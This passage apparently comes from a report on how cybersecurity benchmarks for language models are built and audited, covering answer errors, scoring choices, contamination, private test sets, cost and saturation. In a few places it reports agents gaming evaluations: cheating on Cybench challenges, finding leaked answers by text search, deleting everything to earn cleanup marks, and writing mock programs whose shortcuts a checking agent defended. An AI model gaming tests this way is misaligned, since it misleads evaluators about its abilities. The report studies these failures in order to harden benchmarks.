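|---|---|
| Recorded answer correct | 653 |
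| Recorded answer wrong, models right | 238 |
| Both wrong | 16 |
| Uncertain | 91 |

One confirmed error in RedSage-Bench can be detected with arithmetic alone. The question describes a packet with a 20-byte header and 32 bytes of data. The total is 52 bytes, but the recorded answer is 60.

The 238 confirmed errors are 23.8% of the flags checked and about 0.5% of all 48,662 questions, but neither figure is the benchmarks' error rate. The first covers only questions on which models had agreed on an answer other than the benchmark's, where errors are most likely. The second leaves out any errors in the questions the auditors did not check. Their filter would miss a wrong benchmark answer if most models also gave it or if they split among several options. The auditors would have to check a random sample to estimate the true rate.

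The count of 238 is also slightly uncertain. Two people reviewed 50 of GPT-5.4's decisions. They confirmed 46, found two errors, and could not settle the other two from the cited evidence.

The results show that agreement among models is a poor substitute for checking the answers. In about two thirds of the flagged cases, the recorded answer was right and the models were wrong, so changing every flagged answer to match the majority would have introduced more errors than it removed.

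### A score as the output of a chain

Correct answers are not enough for a reliable score. Berriche and colleagues treat a score as the output of a chain of five stages, which they write as

S(m) = A(E(I(m, P(D)))).

Here *m* is the model and D is the dataset. P turns each item into a prompt, I runs the model on it, E extracts and scores the answer, and A combines the results into one number. A change at any stage can alter the score even if the model's ability stays the same.

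The largest effect the auditors found at the inference stage involved a stop sequence, which is text that ends a model's response as soon as the model produces it. RedSage-Bench's released code uses a line break as its stop sequence. That works for a model that answers immediately with a letter, but the open-weight model Qwen3.6 writes out its reasoning first. Its first line break came before any answer, so every response was empty and it scored 0%. The score rose to 85.9% when the auditors removed the stop sequence, raised the limit on response length, and deleted the reasoning before extracting the answer. They made these changes together, so the increase includes the effect of the longer limit.

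Other choices had similarly large effects:

| Benchmark and model | One choice | Another choice |
|---|---|---|
| SecEval, GPT-5.4 | Limit of 5 tokens (word fragments): 0.3% | Limit of 16 tokens: 81.4% |
| RedSage-Bench, Primus-Merged | Response must match the answer exactly: 0.3% | Response must begin with the answer: 80.0% |
| CTI-Bench root cause, Gemma-4 | Ignore unreadable answers: 100% | Count them as wrong: 0.2% |
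| CTI-Bench attribution, Llama-3.3 | Accept only the right group: 44% | Also accept related groups: 70% |

All 2,189 requests to GPT-5.4 failed because the service that ran it rejected any token limit below 16. The scoring code saved the error messages as answers and occasionally found a correct letter in them, which produced the model's score of 0.3%. Gemma-4's score of 100% is also misleading, because it gave only two readable answers to 1,000 questions and both happened to be right.

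A prompt's answer format can also cause errors. CyberMetric's prompt told models to answer in the form "ANSWER: X", where X stood for the letter of the chosen option. Gemma-4 copied the X itself on 404 of the 500 questions.

Some of these choices have no correct setting. The error messages were plainly a fault, but reasonable people could disagree about whether naming a related group deserves credit. Builders therefore need to state their choices, and many do not. Berriche and colleagues examined 72 settings across the eight benchmarks and found that the documentation omitted 36. For another eight, the documentation conflicted with the released code or the code was inconsistent with itself.

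When the auditors ran all the benchmarks under a common set of rules, nine of the ten models moved at least three places in the rankings on at least one benchmark. On the MMLU questions, all four security-specialised models fell by three to seven places. That benchmark has only 100 questions, but resampling them suggested that chance alone did not explain the changes. A company that chose a specialised model for its lead in the original ranking might have chosen one whose output only matched the scoring code better.

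Builders can limit the damage by publishing the exact prompt and the code that extracts answers. Berriche and colleagues also recommend saving the raw responses, so others can apply a different scoring rule without rerunning the models.

### How far the tasks overlap

The audit also examined whether its 23 tasks measure different abilities. The researchers used principal component analysis, which looks for a few underlying dimensions behind a set of scores, and found that the first dimension explained 95.25% of the variation. They conclude that most tasks separate strong models from weak ones in much the same way, so adding tasks may add little information.

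Ten models are too few to settle this. They range from small specialised models to leading commercial ones, and these large differences in general strength could hide differences in narrower skills. Ten models of similar strength might show more variety. A comparison with random data suggested that the first dimension was not due to chance, but it can't show what that dimension represents.

The figure may also reflect differences in task difficulty. According to the paper, the researchers standardised the columns of a table of 23 tasks by 10 models. If the columns are the models, the first dimension would mostly reflect how difficult the tasks are. Under the common rules, for example, every model scored below 10% on CTI-Bench's attack techniques and above 85% on CyberMetric. Tasks can be hard for every model even when they require different skills.

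The published scores fit this second reading better. RedSage-Qwen3, a specialised model, had the highest score of the ten on CTI-Bench's root-cause task but the second lowest on SECURE's true-or-false questions about CVEs. Across all ten models, the correlation between these two tasks is about −0.07. If one dimension explained 95% of the differences between models, the average correlation between tasks would be about 0.95.

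Models can rank differently on tasks with the same purpose. Berriche and colleagues compared the rankings from CTI-Bench and AthenaBench using Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical rankings and around 0 for unrelated ones. Tau was only 0.29 for the two severity tasks and 0.24 for the two attribution tasks, largely because the benchmarks score answers differently. Before dropping a task as redundant, a builder would need to compare its rankings with another task's under the same scoring rules, using many more models of similar strength.

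## Preventing memorised answers and deciding what to publish

A model can get an item right without doing the task if it has access to the answer. Suppose the item is the unrepaired `parse_record`. If a developer trained the model on part of the same dataset, that part may contain a copy of the function. Pretraining, the long first stage of training on text and code from the internet, may also have included the project's fix commit. An agent may also find the fix during the test, for example in a file that the builders forgot to remove. Each of these problems needs its own safeguards.

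### Duplicates between training and test data

When builders split one collection into a training set and a test set, copies of the same function often end up in both. Ignoring differences in spacing, Ding and colleagues found exact copies of 18.9% of CVEfixes' vulnerable test functions in its training set. For DiverseVul, the figure was still 3.3% after deduplication, because the deduplication method treated the same code with different spacing as two functions. Training on one dataset and testing on another does not solve the problem, because *Out of Distribution, Out of Luck* (2025) found duplicates across seven vulnerability datasets as well as within them.

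Test items copied into the training data can raise scores considerably. In *Chasing Shadows*, Evertz, Risse and colleagues (2025) trained a small code model on three vulnerability datasets, mixing in part of each test set. Adding a fifth of the test items raised F1 by 8 to 11 points, and F1 kept rising almost in proportion as they added more.

The builders of VulSpot, the dataset described in *Beyond the Diff*, also looked for near-duplicates. They cut each function into overlapping sequences of five tokens, the words and symbols of the code, and compared functions by their Jaccard similarity:

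J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|.

The similarity of two functions is the number of sequences they share, divided by the number of different sequences in the two together. Functions count as near-duplicates if their similarity is at least 0.8. When the builders split the C and C++ functions at random, 57% of the vulnerable test functions had a near-duplicate in the training set, usually their own repaired version. Keeping all functions from each commit in the same set reduced this to 16%. The builders also dropped functions that had a near-duplicate in an earlier set, which brought the figure to zero in the splits they released.

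That zero depends on the threshold. A function of 60 tokens has 56 five-token sequences. If the filter counts variable names as tokens, renaming a variable that appears four times, well apart, can change 20 of them. The two versions then share 36 of 76 distinct sequences, a similarity of only 0.47, and the filter will treat them as unrelated functions.

Builders can separate the sets more strictly by project or by date. Szolnoki and Antal (2026), in *JavaVulBench*, did both with about 30,600 Java methods, as Java's functions are called. Their date split trains on CVEs published before 2023 and tests on those from July 2023 onwards. Four small models had these F1 scores:

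| Model | Random split | Split by project | Split by date |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeBERT | 42.2% | 0% | 0% |
| GraphCodeBERT | 34.3% | 25.6% | 9.7% |
| UniXcoder | 44.6% | 29.8% | 17.1% |
| DeepSeek-Coder-1.3B | 34.1% | 6.2% | 33.5% |

All four models did worse on projects they had not seen in training, and CodeBERT classified every method as safe. Copies may explain only part of the drop, since unfamiliar projects can be harder anyway. DeepSeek-Coder did much worse under the project split but hardly worse under the date split, so dataset builders cannot assume one split is always the strictest. Szolnoki and Antal also offer a split with near-duplicates removed, but it currently gives the same result as the random split. Most of the vulnerable methods have a repaired version in the dataset, so the filter probably misses many near-duplicates.

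Splitting by date can also change what a test measures. The Linux kernel's developers have assigned thousands of CVEs a year since February 2024, so recent CVEs in C and C++ code come mostly from the kernel. Of the 1,548 vulnerable functions in VulSpot's date-based C and C++ test set, only 337 come from software other than the kernel. VulSpot provides these 337 as a separate test, because the overall score mostly shows how well a detector works on the kernel.

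Many builders report no safeguard against leakage between training and test data. Nong and colleagues found that 49 of the 90 datasets to which the problem applied did not address it. Another five used a random split without removing duplicates, so 54 reported no effective protection. Of the other 36, 15 removed duplicates, 13 split by date, three split by project and five tried to control contamination from pretraining. Effort is unlikely to be the main reason for the omissions, since builders usually have the dates and project names already. However, a stricter split may leave less data for training.

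### Answers learned in pretraining

Contamination from pretraining is harder to measure because most developers do not publish their training data. Builders can prompt a model to reproduce a test item, but failure to reproduce it is weak evidence that the item was absent from the training data. Evertz and colleagues gave seven models the first halves of 100 commit messages and 100 functions from PrimeVul to complete. No model reproduced any of the missing text, even approximately. They regard this as strong evidence against leakage, but a model could have learned that a function contains an overflow without being able to reproduce its exact text.

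Other tests have found signs of memorised answers. *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026) cites a study in which models had to name the faulty file from only a description of a software bug. They named the correct file up to 76% of the time on SWE-bench Verified, a well-known set of programming tasks, but at most 53% on other repositories. Endor Labs' *Claude Code with Fable 5.2 scores 36.9% SecPass and 64.8% FuncPass* reports that the company removed 63 of the model's solutions in November 2026 because the model had recalled the project's own fix from training. In capture-the-flag tests, *Hackers or Hallucinators?* (2026) describes models that wrote out an entire imagined session, sometimes including the correct flag, without interacting with the target.

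The most direct safeguard is to use only items that appeared after a model's cutoff, the date when its training data ends. This leaves few items for the newest models. *Beyond Passing Tests* lists stated cutoffs as late as June 2026 and reports finding none for several developers, including DeepSeek and Moonshot. A single date can also mislead. Nemotron 3 Ultra's pretraining data ends in September 2025, but its later training data runs to May 2026. VulSpot's builders add new CVEs every month, which keeps up the supply of recent items, but people have had the least time to check the labels on the newest ones.

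Builders can compare a model's scores on older and newer items if a dataset has both. *PentestEval* (2025) does this for a test of attack skills, sorting the flaws separately for each model. Szolnoki and Antal did the same for their date-based test set, where 59% of the items were older than Claude Sonnet 4's cutoff. On a sample of 200 items, six of the eight models scored higher on the newer items alone than on the whole sample, whereas models relying on memory should do worse on newer items. *LLMs for Software Vulnerability Prediction and Prioritization* (2026) describes a similar result in a study of which flaws to fix first.

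These results do not rule out memorisation. Szolnoki and Antal suggest that the older items were harder, which could hide any benefit from having seen them. A CVE's publication date is also an imperfect way to separate seen from unseen items, because the vulnerable code was usually public earlier and the fix often was too.

Builders can alter known items instead. *Test of Time* (2025) describes a common check in which researchers write variants of existing questions and see whether scores fall. A fall may mean the model had memorised the originals, or only that the variants are harder. In security datasets, SecRepoBench's builders rewrite code without changing its behaviour, and PatchBench's builders move old flaws into newer versions of a program. A model may still recognise the altered code. According to Spence and colleagues, 39 of the 48 programs in the reverse-engineering benchmark CREBench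 are slightly modified open-source projects.

Some builders avoid material with well-known answers. PBFuzz leaves out CVEs that have a ready-to-run public exploit, and CHECKMATE leaves out Hack The Box, a hacking practice site, because so many people have published solutions to its challenges. Others accept that models have probably seen the code and add a partial check. *RealVuln* (2026) describes a test on 26 public repositories that includes 120 pieces of safe code as traps. Remembering that a file had a flaw does not help a model recognise the safe code in the same file. The traps can expose a model that flags too much safe code, but memorised flaws may still raise a model's detection rate.

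Private cases give stronger protection against memorised answers. SecCodeBench-V2, for example, uses anonymised cases from industry. However, testing a model that runs on its developer's servers means sending the cases there, and the dataset's builders then rely on the developer not to train on them.

### SRE-Bench's private programs

Spence and colleagues argue that reverse engineering needs especially strict protection against memorisation. An analyst normally starts without knowing what a compiled program does, so a model that recognises the program can skip much of the work, even if it has never seen the test question. They therefore wrote every program in SRE-Bench from scratch, which took more than 5,000 expert hours.

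The benchmark has 19 programs in five groups:

| Group | Programs | What the agent must do |
|---|---|---|
| Network protocols | 4 | Write a client that can complete every stage of an unknown protocol |
| Games | 4 | Trigger hidden behaviour that normal play does not reach |
| File formats | 4 | Decode archives and write an encoder for the format |
| Simulated malware | 4 | Undo the program's effects without damaging the user's data |
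| Firmware | 3 | Gain increasing control of a simulated device |

The developers had an average of six years of experience in reverse engineering. They wrote the programs in C, C++, Rust and Go from private specifications, and did not share source code between programs or take it from public projects. They wrote their own protection software, with 44 techniques for making a program harder to analyse, more than half of which have no known public implementation.

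The team compiled each of the 16 programs outside the firmware group in 16 ways. Eight versions have no added protection and cover every combination of three choices: whether the compiler optimises the code, whether function names remain, and whether the program includes its libraries. The other eight each use a different set of protections. The three firmware programs have their own protections and come in two versions each. This gives 16 × 16 + 3 × 2 = 262 binaries, or compiled programs, each with six automatically scored tasks, for a total of 1,572 tasks.

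Every program has a private reference solution that earns full marks. The team reruns it after changes to check that the tasks can still be solved. They also had agents attack unfinished versions of the benchmark, looking for ways to earn marks without reverse engineering. In one early version, the name of a hidden behaviour was still readable in the binary, so an agent could find it with a text search. The team removed the name and added an automatic check for similar leaks.

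To test whether private code and realistic size mattered, Spence and colleagues set a similar compression task on three programs. Each came in eight versions without added protection:

| Program | Origin | Solved by GPT-5.6 Sol | Average time | Solved by GPT-5.5 | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal | Private, about 1,100 lines | 8 of 8 | 4.5 minutes | 8 of 8 | 7 minutes |
| Gzip variant | Public program with about 200 lines changed | 8 of 8 | 9.9 minutes | 8 of 8 | 10.8 minutes |
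| RevCompress | Private, full-sized | 7 of 8 | 94.6 minutes | 3 of 8 | 97.4 minutes |

Only RevCompress separated the two models. The first row shows that a program can be too easy to do this even if it is private. The second suggests that changing a few hundred lines of a familiar program doesn't make it hard enough either.

Spence and colleagues attribute the easy result on the Gzip variant to its public source code. This is plausible, but the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of memorisation, because RevCompress may also have a more complicated design. A stricter test would compare a public and a private program of similar size and complexity. The comparison also covers only one kind of task and two models from the same developer.

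SRE-Bench is private, but it is not difficult for every model. GPT-6 Astra fully solved 82.3% of the binaries for which it produced a gradable result. The benchmark also relies on just 19 programs staying secret. If the source code of a program outside the firmware group leaked, all 16 of its binaries would be compromised.

### Answers found during the test

Even a new item can give a misleading score if an agent can find the answer while working on it. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026), an audit for the security company Dreadnode, examined 22 models on 23 Cybench challenges. Under neutral instructions, 37.1% of passes involved cheating. Excluding those passes lowers the average pass rate from 41.5% to 26.1%.

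Cutting off network access prevents agents from looking up published answers. In CWE-bench, each attempt runs in an isolated environment that can reach only the service running the model. This doesn't help if the model learned the answer in pretraining. Nor does it help if the answer is already inside the environment, so SRE-Bench also removes the grading code, reference solutions and development files. It gives agents no feedback on their score during a run.

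Isolating agents from the internet can make a task less realistic, since security analysts normally consult documentation online. Some tasks also require internet access. In ReproBench, for instance, agents have to obtain a device's firmware themselves. In such cases, builders can keep full records of each attempt and check how the agent reached its answer.

### CWE-bench's public and private scores

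Builders can also divide a dataset into a public part and a private held-out set. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues published 100 of CWE-bench's 250 tasks, held back the other 150, and tested 11 agents on both parts. An agent's two pass@1 scores differed by an average of 2.7 points in either direction. Six agents did better on the public tasks and five on the private ones, and the public score was only about 0.7 points higher on average.

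The agents' rankings were also similar, with a Spearman correlation of 0.82, where 1 means identical rankings. The same six agents ranked highest on both parts, but in a different order. The lower five changed places more, with Kimi K3.1 Pro rising from last on the public tasks to seventh on the private ones.

For a new dataset, a small gap between scores on the public and private tasks mainly shows that the two sets are about equally difficult. It cannot show that the public tasks resist contamination, because they were almost certainly published too late for the tested models to have learned them in pretraining.

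The scores will be more useful as a baseline. If later models improve much more on the public tasks than on the private ones, contamination will be a likely explanation. A modest difference for one agent would not be enough, because with 100 tasks in one part and 150 in the other, chance in how the tasks were split could produce a gap of about ten points. The largest gap so far, 7.8 points for Hy4 Preview, is within that range. A similar shift across many new models would be stronger evidence, particularly if older models showed none on the same tasks.

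### Publishing, restricting or withholding

Publishing a dataset lets other researchers repeat the results and correct mistakes. Auditors could find 338 inconsistent tasks in CyberGym because they had access to the tasks. But future models can then be trained on the published items and their answers. If the dataset includes working exploits for real software, attackers may also be able to use them on unpatched systems.

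Builders have settled on different compromises:

| Dataset | What outsiders can obtain | What stays private |
|---|---|---|
| VulSpot | All functions and labels, with monthly additions | Nothing |
| CWE-bench | 100 tasks, with verifiers, reference patches and records of 4,400 attempts | 150 tasks |
| SecBench | 3,000 questions | 44,910 questions |
| SRE-Bench | A description of the design | All programs and tasks |

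Outsiders can inspect CWE-bench's public tasks, report errors and recalculate the scores on them. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues will also test agents on the private tasks on request. But publishing the reference patches and successful attempts makes future contamination of the public tasks more likely, and outsiders will have a harder time finding errors in the private ones.

For SecBench, Jing and colleagues released 2,730 multiple-choice and 270 short-answer questions, about 6% of the 47,910 in the full set. Outsiders can check those questions but cannot reproduce the paper's scores, which cover the whole set. Keeping the rest private may not prevent contamination, because many of the questions came from exams and books that models may have already seen.

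Spence and colleagues went further and treated their own paper as a possible leak. They had a small model try to recover the program details they planned to mention, and published only what it could learn from the binaries with little effort. They also replaced the names of important algorithms in the paper with those of similar ones. They run SRE-Bench for other researchers on request and report the results, so outsiders can compare models but cannot check whether a task or its grader is faulty. The reference solutions show that the graders accept a correct answer, but readers have to trust the team's audits for evidence that the graders reject wrong ones.

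Nong and colleagues found that executable datasets were published less often than code-sample datasets, with 12 of 24 public compared with 33 of 41. Across all 93 datasets they examined, builders explicitly withheld only five, a small share of those missing, and often promised to release them once the paper was accepted or published. Most of the other missing datasets come from papers that did not mention availability.

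Whether to withhold a dataset depends partly on where its flaws came from. SRE-Bench's programs are not in use anywhere, and CWE-bench's injected flaws exist only in the altered copies, so exploits for them would be of limited use to an attacker. The main reason to withhold these items is to keep models from learning the answers. Fixes for real CVEs are often already public, so withholding a dataset of them does less to prevent contamination. But most CVEs have no public PoC, so releasing new, working exploits could give attackers exploits they did not have.

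## Counting the cost and how long the dataset lasts

Private items protect a dataset from memorised answers, but builders often have to make them from scratch, which takes far more work than collecting public ones. Published estimates of effort range from less than a second to hundreds of hours per item, mostly because they cover different kinds of work.

### What the published figures buy

Most of the figures are for hours of human work, but language-model agents now do some of that work. *CVE-Factory* (Luo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a team of agents that turns CVE records into repair tasks, and a similar pipeline produced SEC-bench.

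| Dataset or study | Published effort | What it bought |
|---|---|---|
| VinJ | 0.4 seconds of computing per sample | A function in which a tool has tried to insert a flaw |
| Risse and colleagues' audit | Over 150 hours | Verdicts on 300 existing labels |
| Devign | About 600 hours | Researchers' judgements of which commits fixed vulnerabilities |
| CVE-Bench | 5 to 24 person-hours per CVE | A running web application and a working exploit |
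| Earlier study cited in *ARVO* | Over 3,600 hours | 368 reproduced vulnerabilities |
| SRE-Bench | Over 5,000 expert hours | 19 new programs, their protection software and their graders |
| SEC-bench | $0.87 per case | A reproduced flaw with a PoC and a patch |
| CVE-Factory | 48 minutes of machine time per CVE | A repair task that people have not yet checked |

Automatically generated samples can take much longer to check than to produce. At VinJ's speed, a computer generates 1,000 samples in under seven minutes. Reading them at half an hour each, roughly the pace of Risse's team, would take 500 hours, and only about 69% would be vulnerable.

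Zhu and colleagues report that each vulnerability in CVE-Bench typically took 5 to 24 hours, including setting up the application and completing the exploit. For all 40 CVEs, that comes to between 200 and 960 hours, or 5 to 24 weeks of full-time work for one person. The real total probably lies well inside those limits, since some CVEs will have been quick and others slow. Work on CVEs that the team failed to reproduce would add to this total, and work on the graders probably would too.

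SRE-Bench's 5,000 hours give three different averages:

| Divided by | Hours each | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| 19 programs | About 263 | How much work went into each piece of software? |
| 262 binaries | About 19 | How much work went into each file an agent can analyse? |
| 1,572 tasks | About 3 | How much work went into each scored result? |

SRE-Bench's tasks overlap, so the last figure is not good evidence that it is cheaper than CVE-Bench. For example, a decoder that handles the hardest archive in the file-format group also handles the five easier ones. The figure per binary is also no guide to the cost of adding another, because the team can recompile an existing program with little extra work.

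The hours per program are the relevant figure for a builder who wants more variety, but even that figure may be too low. Spence and colleagues wrote separate source code for every program, but their appendix describes the four games as versions of one game in four programming languages. It also mentions such versions in the network and firmware groups. If each of the five groups has a single design, the benchmark took about 1,000 hours per design. Some of those hours went into shared protection software, which the team could reuse in a sixth design.

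### Where the time goes

One CVE-Bench task shows why a single flaw can take days of work. According to the public record, several functions in a plugin for WordPress, a program for running websites, lacked a permission check. Zhu and colleagues had to set up the website and its database in two connected containers (isolated environments for running software). They then used the published patch to locate the flaw and wrote an exploit that deleted database entries.

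The CVE-Bench grader needed more work because an agent might use any of the eight kinds of attack the benchmark accepts. It checks, among other things, whether the site still responds and whether a database table has changed.

Finding a trigger is slow even when the code is available. Zhang and Chen cite OSS-Fuzz documentation, which estimates that writing one fuzzing harness typically takes several hours and requires knowledge of the project. They give this kind of effort as a reason earlier label audits checked only 50 to 100 functions per dataset.

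Luo and colleagues timed each stage of their pipeline over 2,000 reproductions. The agent that writes the task description, tests and reference solution was the quickest, taking an average of 5.9 minutes. The other five agents, which gather information, build the environment, and get the environment, tests and solution to work together, each took between 11 and 15 minutes.

Unusual software can cause more trouble than software with several parts. Tasks with two containers succeeded slightly more often than tasks with one, because 83% of the two-container tasks were ordinary web applications with a database. Single containers often held harder cases, such as memory errors in C. The success rate was lower for tasks with three or four containers than for tasks with two, because their services are harder to connect.

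Review adds time that builders seldom report. When two reviewers disagree, they have to discuss the case or bring in someone else, as the CyberGym auditors did for 107 tasks. Repairing a verifier can mean redesigning the task. While testing SRE-Bench's simulated malware, Spence and colleagues found that agents could try to earn marks by deleting everything. The grader now plants harmless files and gives credit only if the agent's cleanup tool preserves them.

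### What automation saves

Lee and colleagues report a cost of $0.87 for each of SEC-bench's 200 verified cases, or $174 in all. Even if they spent $0.87 on each of the 898 candidates, a verified case cost less than $4. But two researchers inspected every case, and that figure almost certainly excludes their time. If each spent ten minutes per case, they spent about 67 hours in total.

CVE-Factory averaged 48 minutes per task when it rebuilt 215 PatchEval tasks that experts had made by hand. Luo and colleagues compare this with CVE-Bench's 5 to 24 hours and calculate that their pipeline is 6 to 30 times faster, but the comparison is between machine time and people's time, and between repair tasks and attack tasks. They also report that 20 copies of the pipeline finished all 215 tasks in under five hours. At 48 minutes per task, 20 copies would need 8.6 hours, so the two figures probably do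 not measure the same thing.

On these tasks, 95% of CVE-Factory's repairs passed the experts' tests in the experts' environments. A language model rated 74% of CVE-Factory's tests as at least as thorough as the experts' tests.

The pipeline did worse on 554 recent CVEs that no expert had already turned into tasks. It reported success on 499, but people rejected 187 of those, leaving 312, or 56% of the CVEs it attempted. The paper's headline rate of 66.2% excludes CVEs that the researchers considered impossible to reproduce. If the 48-minute average also held here, each accepted task took about 85 minutes of machine time, plus the human review.

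In 94 of the rejected tasks, the agents had written a mock version of the vulnerable program instead of using the real one. They had no access to the real source code in 42 of these, for example because it was behind a paywall. In another 51 rejected tasks, the tests searched the source code for certain text and never ran an attack. The Last Secure Code Benchmark reports the same fault in many of the CVE-Factory tests it reused.

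All the agents had instructions to avoid mock programs and text searches, and the last one had to find and fix any that appeared. For one CVE, the first agent noted that the repository was complex and selected a single file. Later agents inherited such decisions, and the checking agent sometimes defended them. The automatic checks could not catch every case, because a test can fail on a mock flaw and pass after a mock repair.

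Luo and colleagues then tried to automate the human review. Their first model judge made 16 false positives in 70 cases, mostly because it accepted the other agents' excuses. After they added examples and stricter instructions, including one to ignore those excuses, its verdicts matched human reviewers' on 500 CVEs. Its true error rate could still be as high as about 0.6%. A judge this accurate would remove much of the remaining human work, but people had to review those 500 CVEs to establish its accuracy.

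### The cost of running the test

Builders also have to pay to run the models they test, and they cannot estimate the bill from a model's strength. In SRE-Bench's public runs, GPT-5.6 Sol cost an average of $42.50 per binary, so one attempt at all 262 would cost about $11,000. GPT-6 Astra solved far more binaries than Sol but cost only $13.50 per binary, while GLM-5.2 cost $26.60 and fully solved none.

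OpenAI's and Anthropic's models also ran in an internal setting, without safety filters or a spending limit. These 16,768 attempts cost the equivalent of about $566,000. If SRE-Bench's experts had earned $100 an hour, their 5,000 hours building the benchmark would have cost $500,000, slightly less than testing five models.

### How long the difficulty lasts

A test that takes months to build may be too easy by the time it is ready. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) spent five months designing, building and securing Zero Energy, a cyber range (a simulated network for testing attacks). An earlier AISI range imitated a small, weakly defended company, and a model first completed it in April 2026. Zero Energy had stronger defences and no deliberately planted way in.

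AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both models solved the range in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol never did. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports 11 completed runs for GPT-6 Astra and 12 for GPT-6.2 Astra. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that the institute had "expected this range to hold for a lot longer". The models ran with their cyber safeguards off, so the results do not show what ordinary users could do with them.

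The Zero Energy range is closer to one very large item than to a dataset, so scores on it can jump from 0% to 100% between one model and the next. Scores on a dataset with easy and hard items would normally rise more gradually. Evaluators can still use Zero Energy to compare models by speed and cost. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra.

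How much difficulty remains in SRE-Bench depends on the model and the conditions:

| Model | Public runs: fully solved, of gradable results | Internal runs: pass@1 | Internal runs: pass@4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 82.3% | 88.0% | 99.2% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Not tested | 82.1% | 98.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 31.5% | 55.8% | Not shown here |

GPT-6 Astra's public score covers only 181 binaries, mainly because the model often refused the others on safety grounds. It fully solved 149 of them, or 57% of the full set of 262. In the internal pass@4 results, it solved all but two binaries at least once in four attempts. GPT-5.6 Sol's internal score also depended heavily on the settings, rising from 5.8% at medium reasoning effort to 55.8% at the maximum.

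SRE-Bench can therefore barely measure further gains in whether the best models can ever solve a binary, but it can still measure how reliably they do so. GPT-6 Astra solved 69 binaries in some attempts and failed on them in others, and an analyst without the private grader would not know which attempt to trust. The benchmark also remains hard for weaker models. Four of the eight models in the public runs fully solved fewer than 4% of their gradable binaries.

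Benchmarks from 2025 stayed difficult for longer:

| Benchmark | Best score in its first paper | Later score |
|---|---|---|
| CVE-Bench | 13% (March 2025) | 93% (by August 2026) |
| SEC-bench, repair tasks | 34.0% (June 2025) | 97.3% (2026) |
| CyberGym | 11.9% (June 2025; 22.0% in a later revision) | 85.3% (November 2026) |

These comparisons are rough because the agents, limits and sometimes the benchmark versions differ. Memorised fixes and lenient checks probably also raised SEC-bench's later score. Still, all three benchmarks went from hard to mostly solved in about a year and a half. CVE-Bench's 200 to 960 hours of building work, spread over 17 months, come to 12 to 56 hours for each month of use.

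Newer benchmarks may not last that long. ExploitBench, a test of exploit development, appeared in May 2026. By September, *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's launch announcement for the model, reported that the model had scored 100% on it. In July, Constantin quoted a warning from Stanford's AI Index that tests meant to last for years "are saturated in months". She also reported that David Slater said his company's agents had beaten every public cyber benchmark within four weeks.

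If a test may last only a few months, a builder has less reason to spend a year on one fixed set of items. Automated pipelines make errors, but they become more attractive because they can supply replacements. But they cannot replace every kind of item. Agents solved the cheaper alternatives to SRE-Bench's private, full-sized programs for less than $3 per attempt on average.

### Keeping a dataset current

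Luo and colleagues built LiveCVEBench from their checked reproductions. It began with 190 tasks, and they add more as new CVEs appear. The public CVE list gained 7,152 entries in December 2025 alone, but many concern proprietary software or special hardware, or lack the detail needed to reproduce them. The 554 candidates came from eight months of records. The researchers favoured CVEs with a public exploit or patch, limited the number from any one repository or weakness type, and used a language model to remove unsuitable cases.

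Nearly all the models Luo and colleagues tested did worse on CVEs published after the model's release than on earlier ones. They attribute this mainly to less familiar repositories. Qwen3-Coder, for example, took an average of 6.4 steps to make its first successful edit on older CVEs and 10.3 on newer ones. New tasks restore some difficulty, but they also change what a score means. To compare a new model with an old one, builders have to run both on the same set of tasks, which means paying to run the old model again.

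Corrections create the same problem on a smaller scale. If CyberGym repaired all 338 of its inconsistent tasks, earlier scores would no longer apply to the corrected version. Rerunning models on only those tasks would save money, and would be enough if the other 1,169 tasks and the testing conditions stayed the same. If the conditions changed, they might account for a change in score.

Builders can also make later corrections easier by saving their evidence. Zhang and Chen store the source code, environment, inputs and logs behind their verdicts, with a script that repeats the test. Where possible, they put these in a container, so that later reviewers do not have to restore the old program. They also record a digital fingerprint of each file, which reveals any change, and keep the original labels alongside the corrected ones.

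Datasets that use NVD fields need attention even when their code stays the same. Since NIST narrowed its work in April 2026, a monthly update may bring in CVEs with no NVD category or severity score, and NIST may add these later. If one team downloads a record before NIST adds a category and another downloads it afterwards, they could have the same code but different labels, and a model's answer might count as correct in only one copy. Saving a dated copy of each record with every version of the dataset prevents this, but preserves any mistakes in the record until the builders check it again.

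## Finding the builders' assumptions in the dataset

A dataset's scores can mislead if the builders' idea of the task is narrower than the reader's, even when the labels are correct, the verifiers are sound and no model has seen the items. Researchers treat this as a problem of construct validity, the degree to which a score measures the ability that the builders say it measures. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) explains that nobody can measure an ability such as mathematical reasoning directly, the way they can measure a person's height. Builders have to choose tasks that stand in for the ability, and those tasks may leave out part of it or depend on something else.

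For *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), 29 experts reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks from six leading conferences. Just over half of the papers (53.4%) gave any evidence that the benchmark measured what it was meant to. Most papers defined the ability they tested, but almost half of those definitions were contested. About an eighth of the benchmarks took all their items from easily obtained datasets. Reusing such data can distort scores. For example, exams that ban calculators use numbers that make the arithmetic easy, so a model's score on them does not predict how it handles larger numbers.

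These percentages cover all kinds of language-model benchmarks, and they are approximate because reviewers who coded the same papers agreed only moderately. Security benchmarks have similar problems. For example, some tests of threat analysis consist mostly of knowledge questions.

### What counts as a vulnerability

Most research on detecting vulnerabilities with machine learning gives the model one function to classify as vulnerable or not. Risse and colleagues found this format in 88% of 81 papers from leading conferences and journals. The format allows only those two answers, even when the correct one depends on code outside the function, as it did for all 151 functions that the team confirmed as vulnerable. For example, one function in DiverseVul, from the machine-learning library TensorFlow, crashes if a caller passes zero as the number of parts to split data into, but the function's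 own code does not show whether any caller can pass zero.

Detectors still score well on these datasets. To find out how, Risse's team trained a simple classifier on the word counts of each function, which leave out word order. It did about as well as the leading detectors. This shows that a high score is possible without following the program's logic, though it does not prove that the leading detectors ignore that logic.

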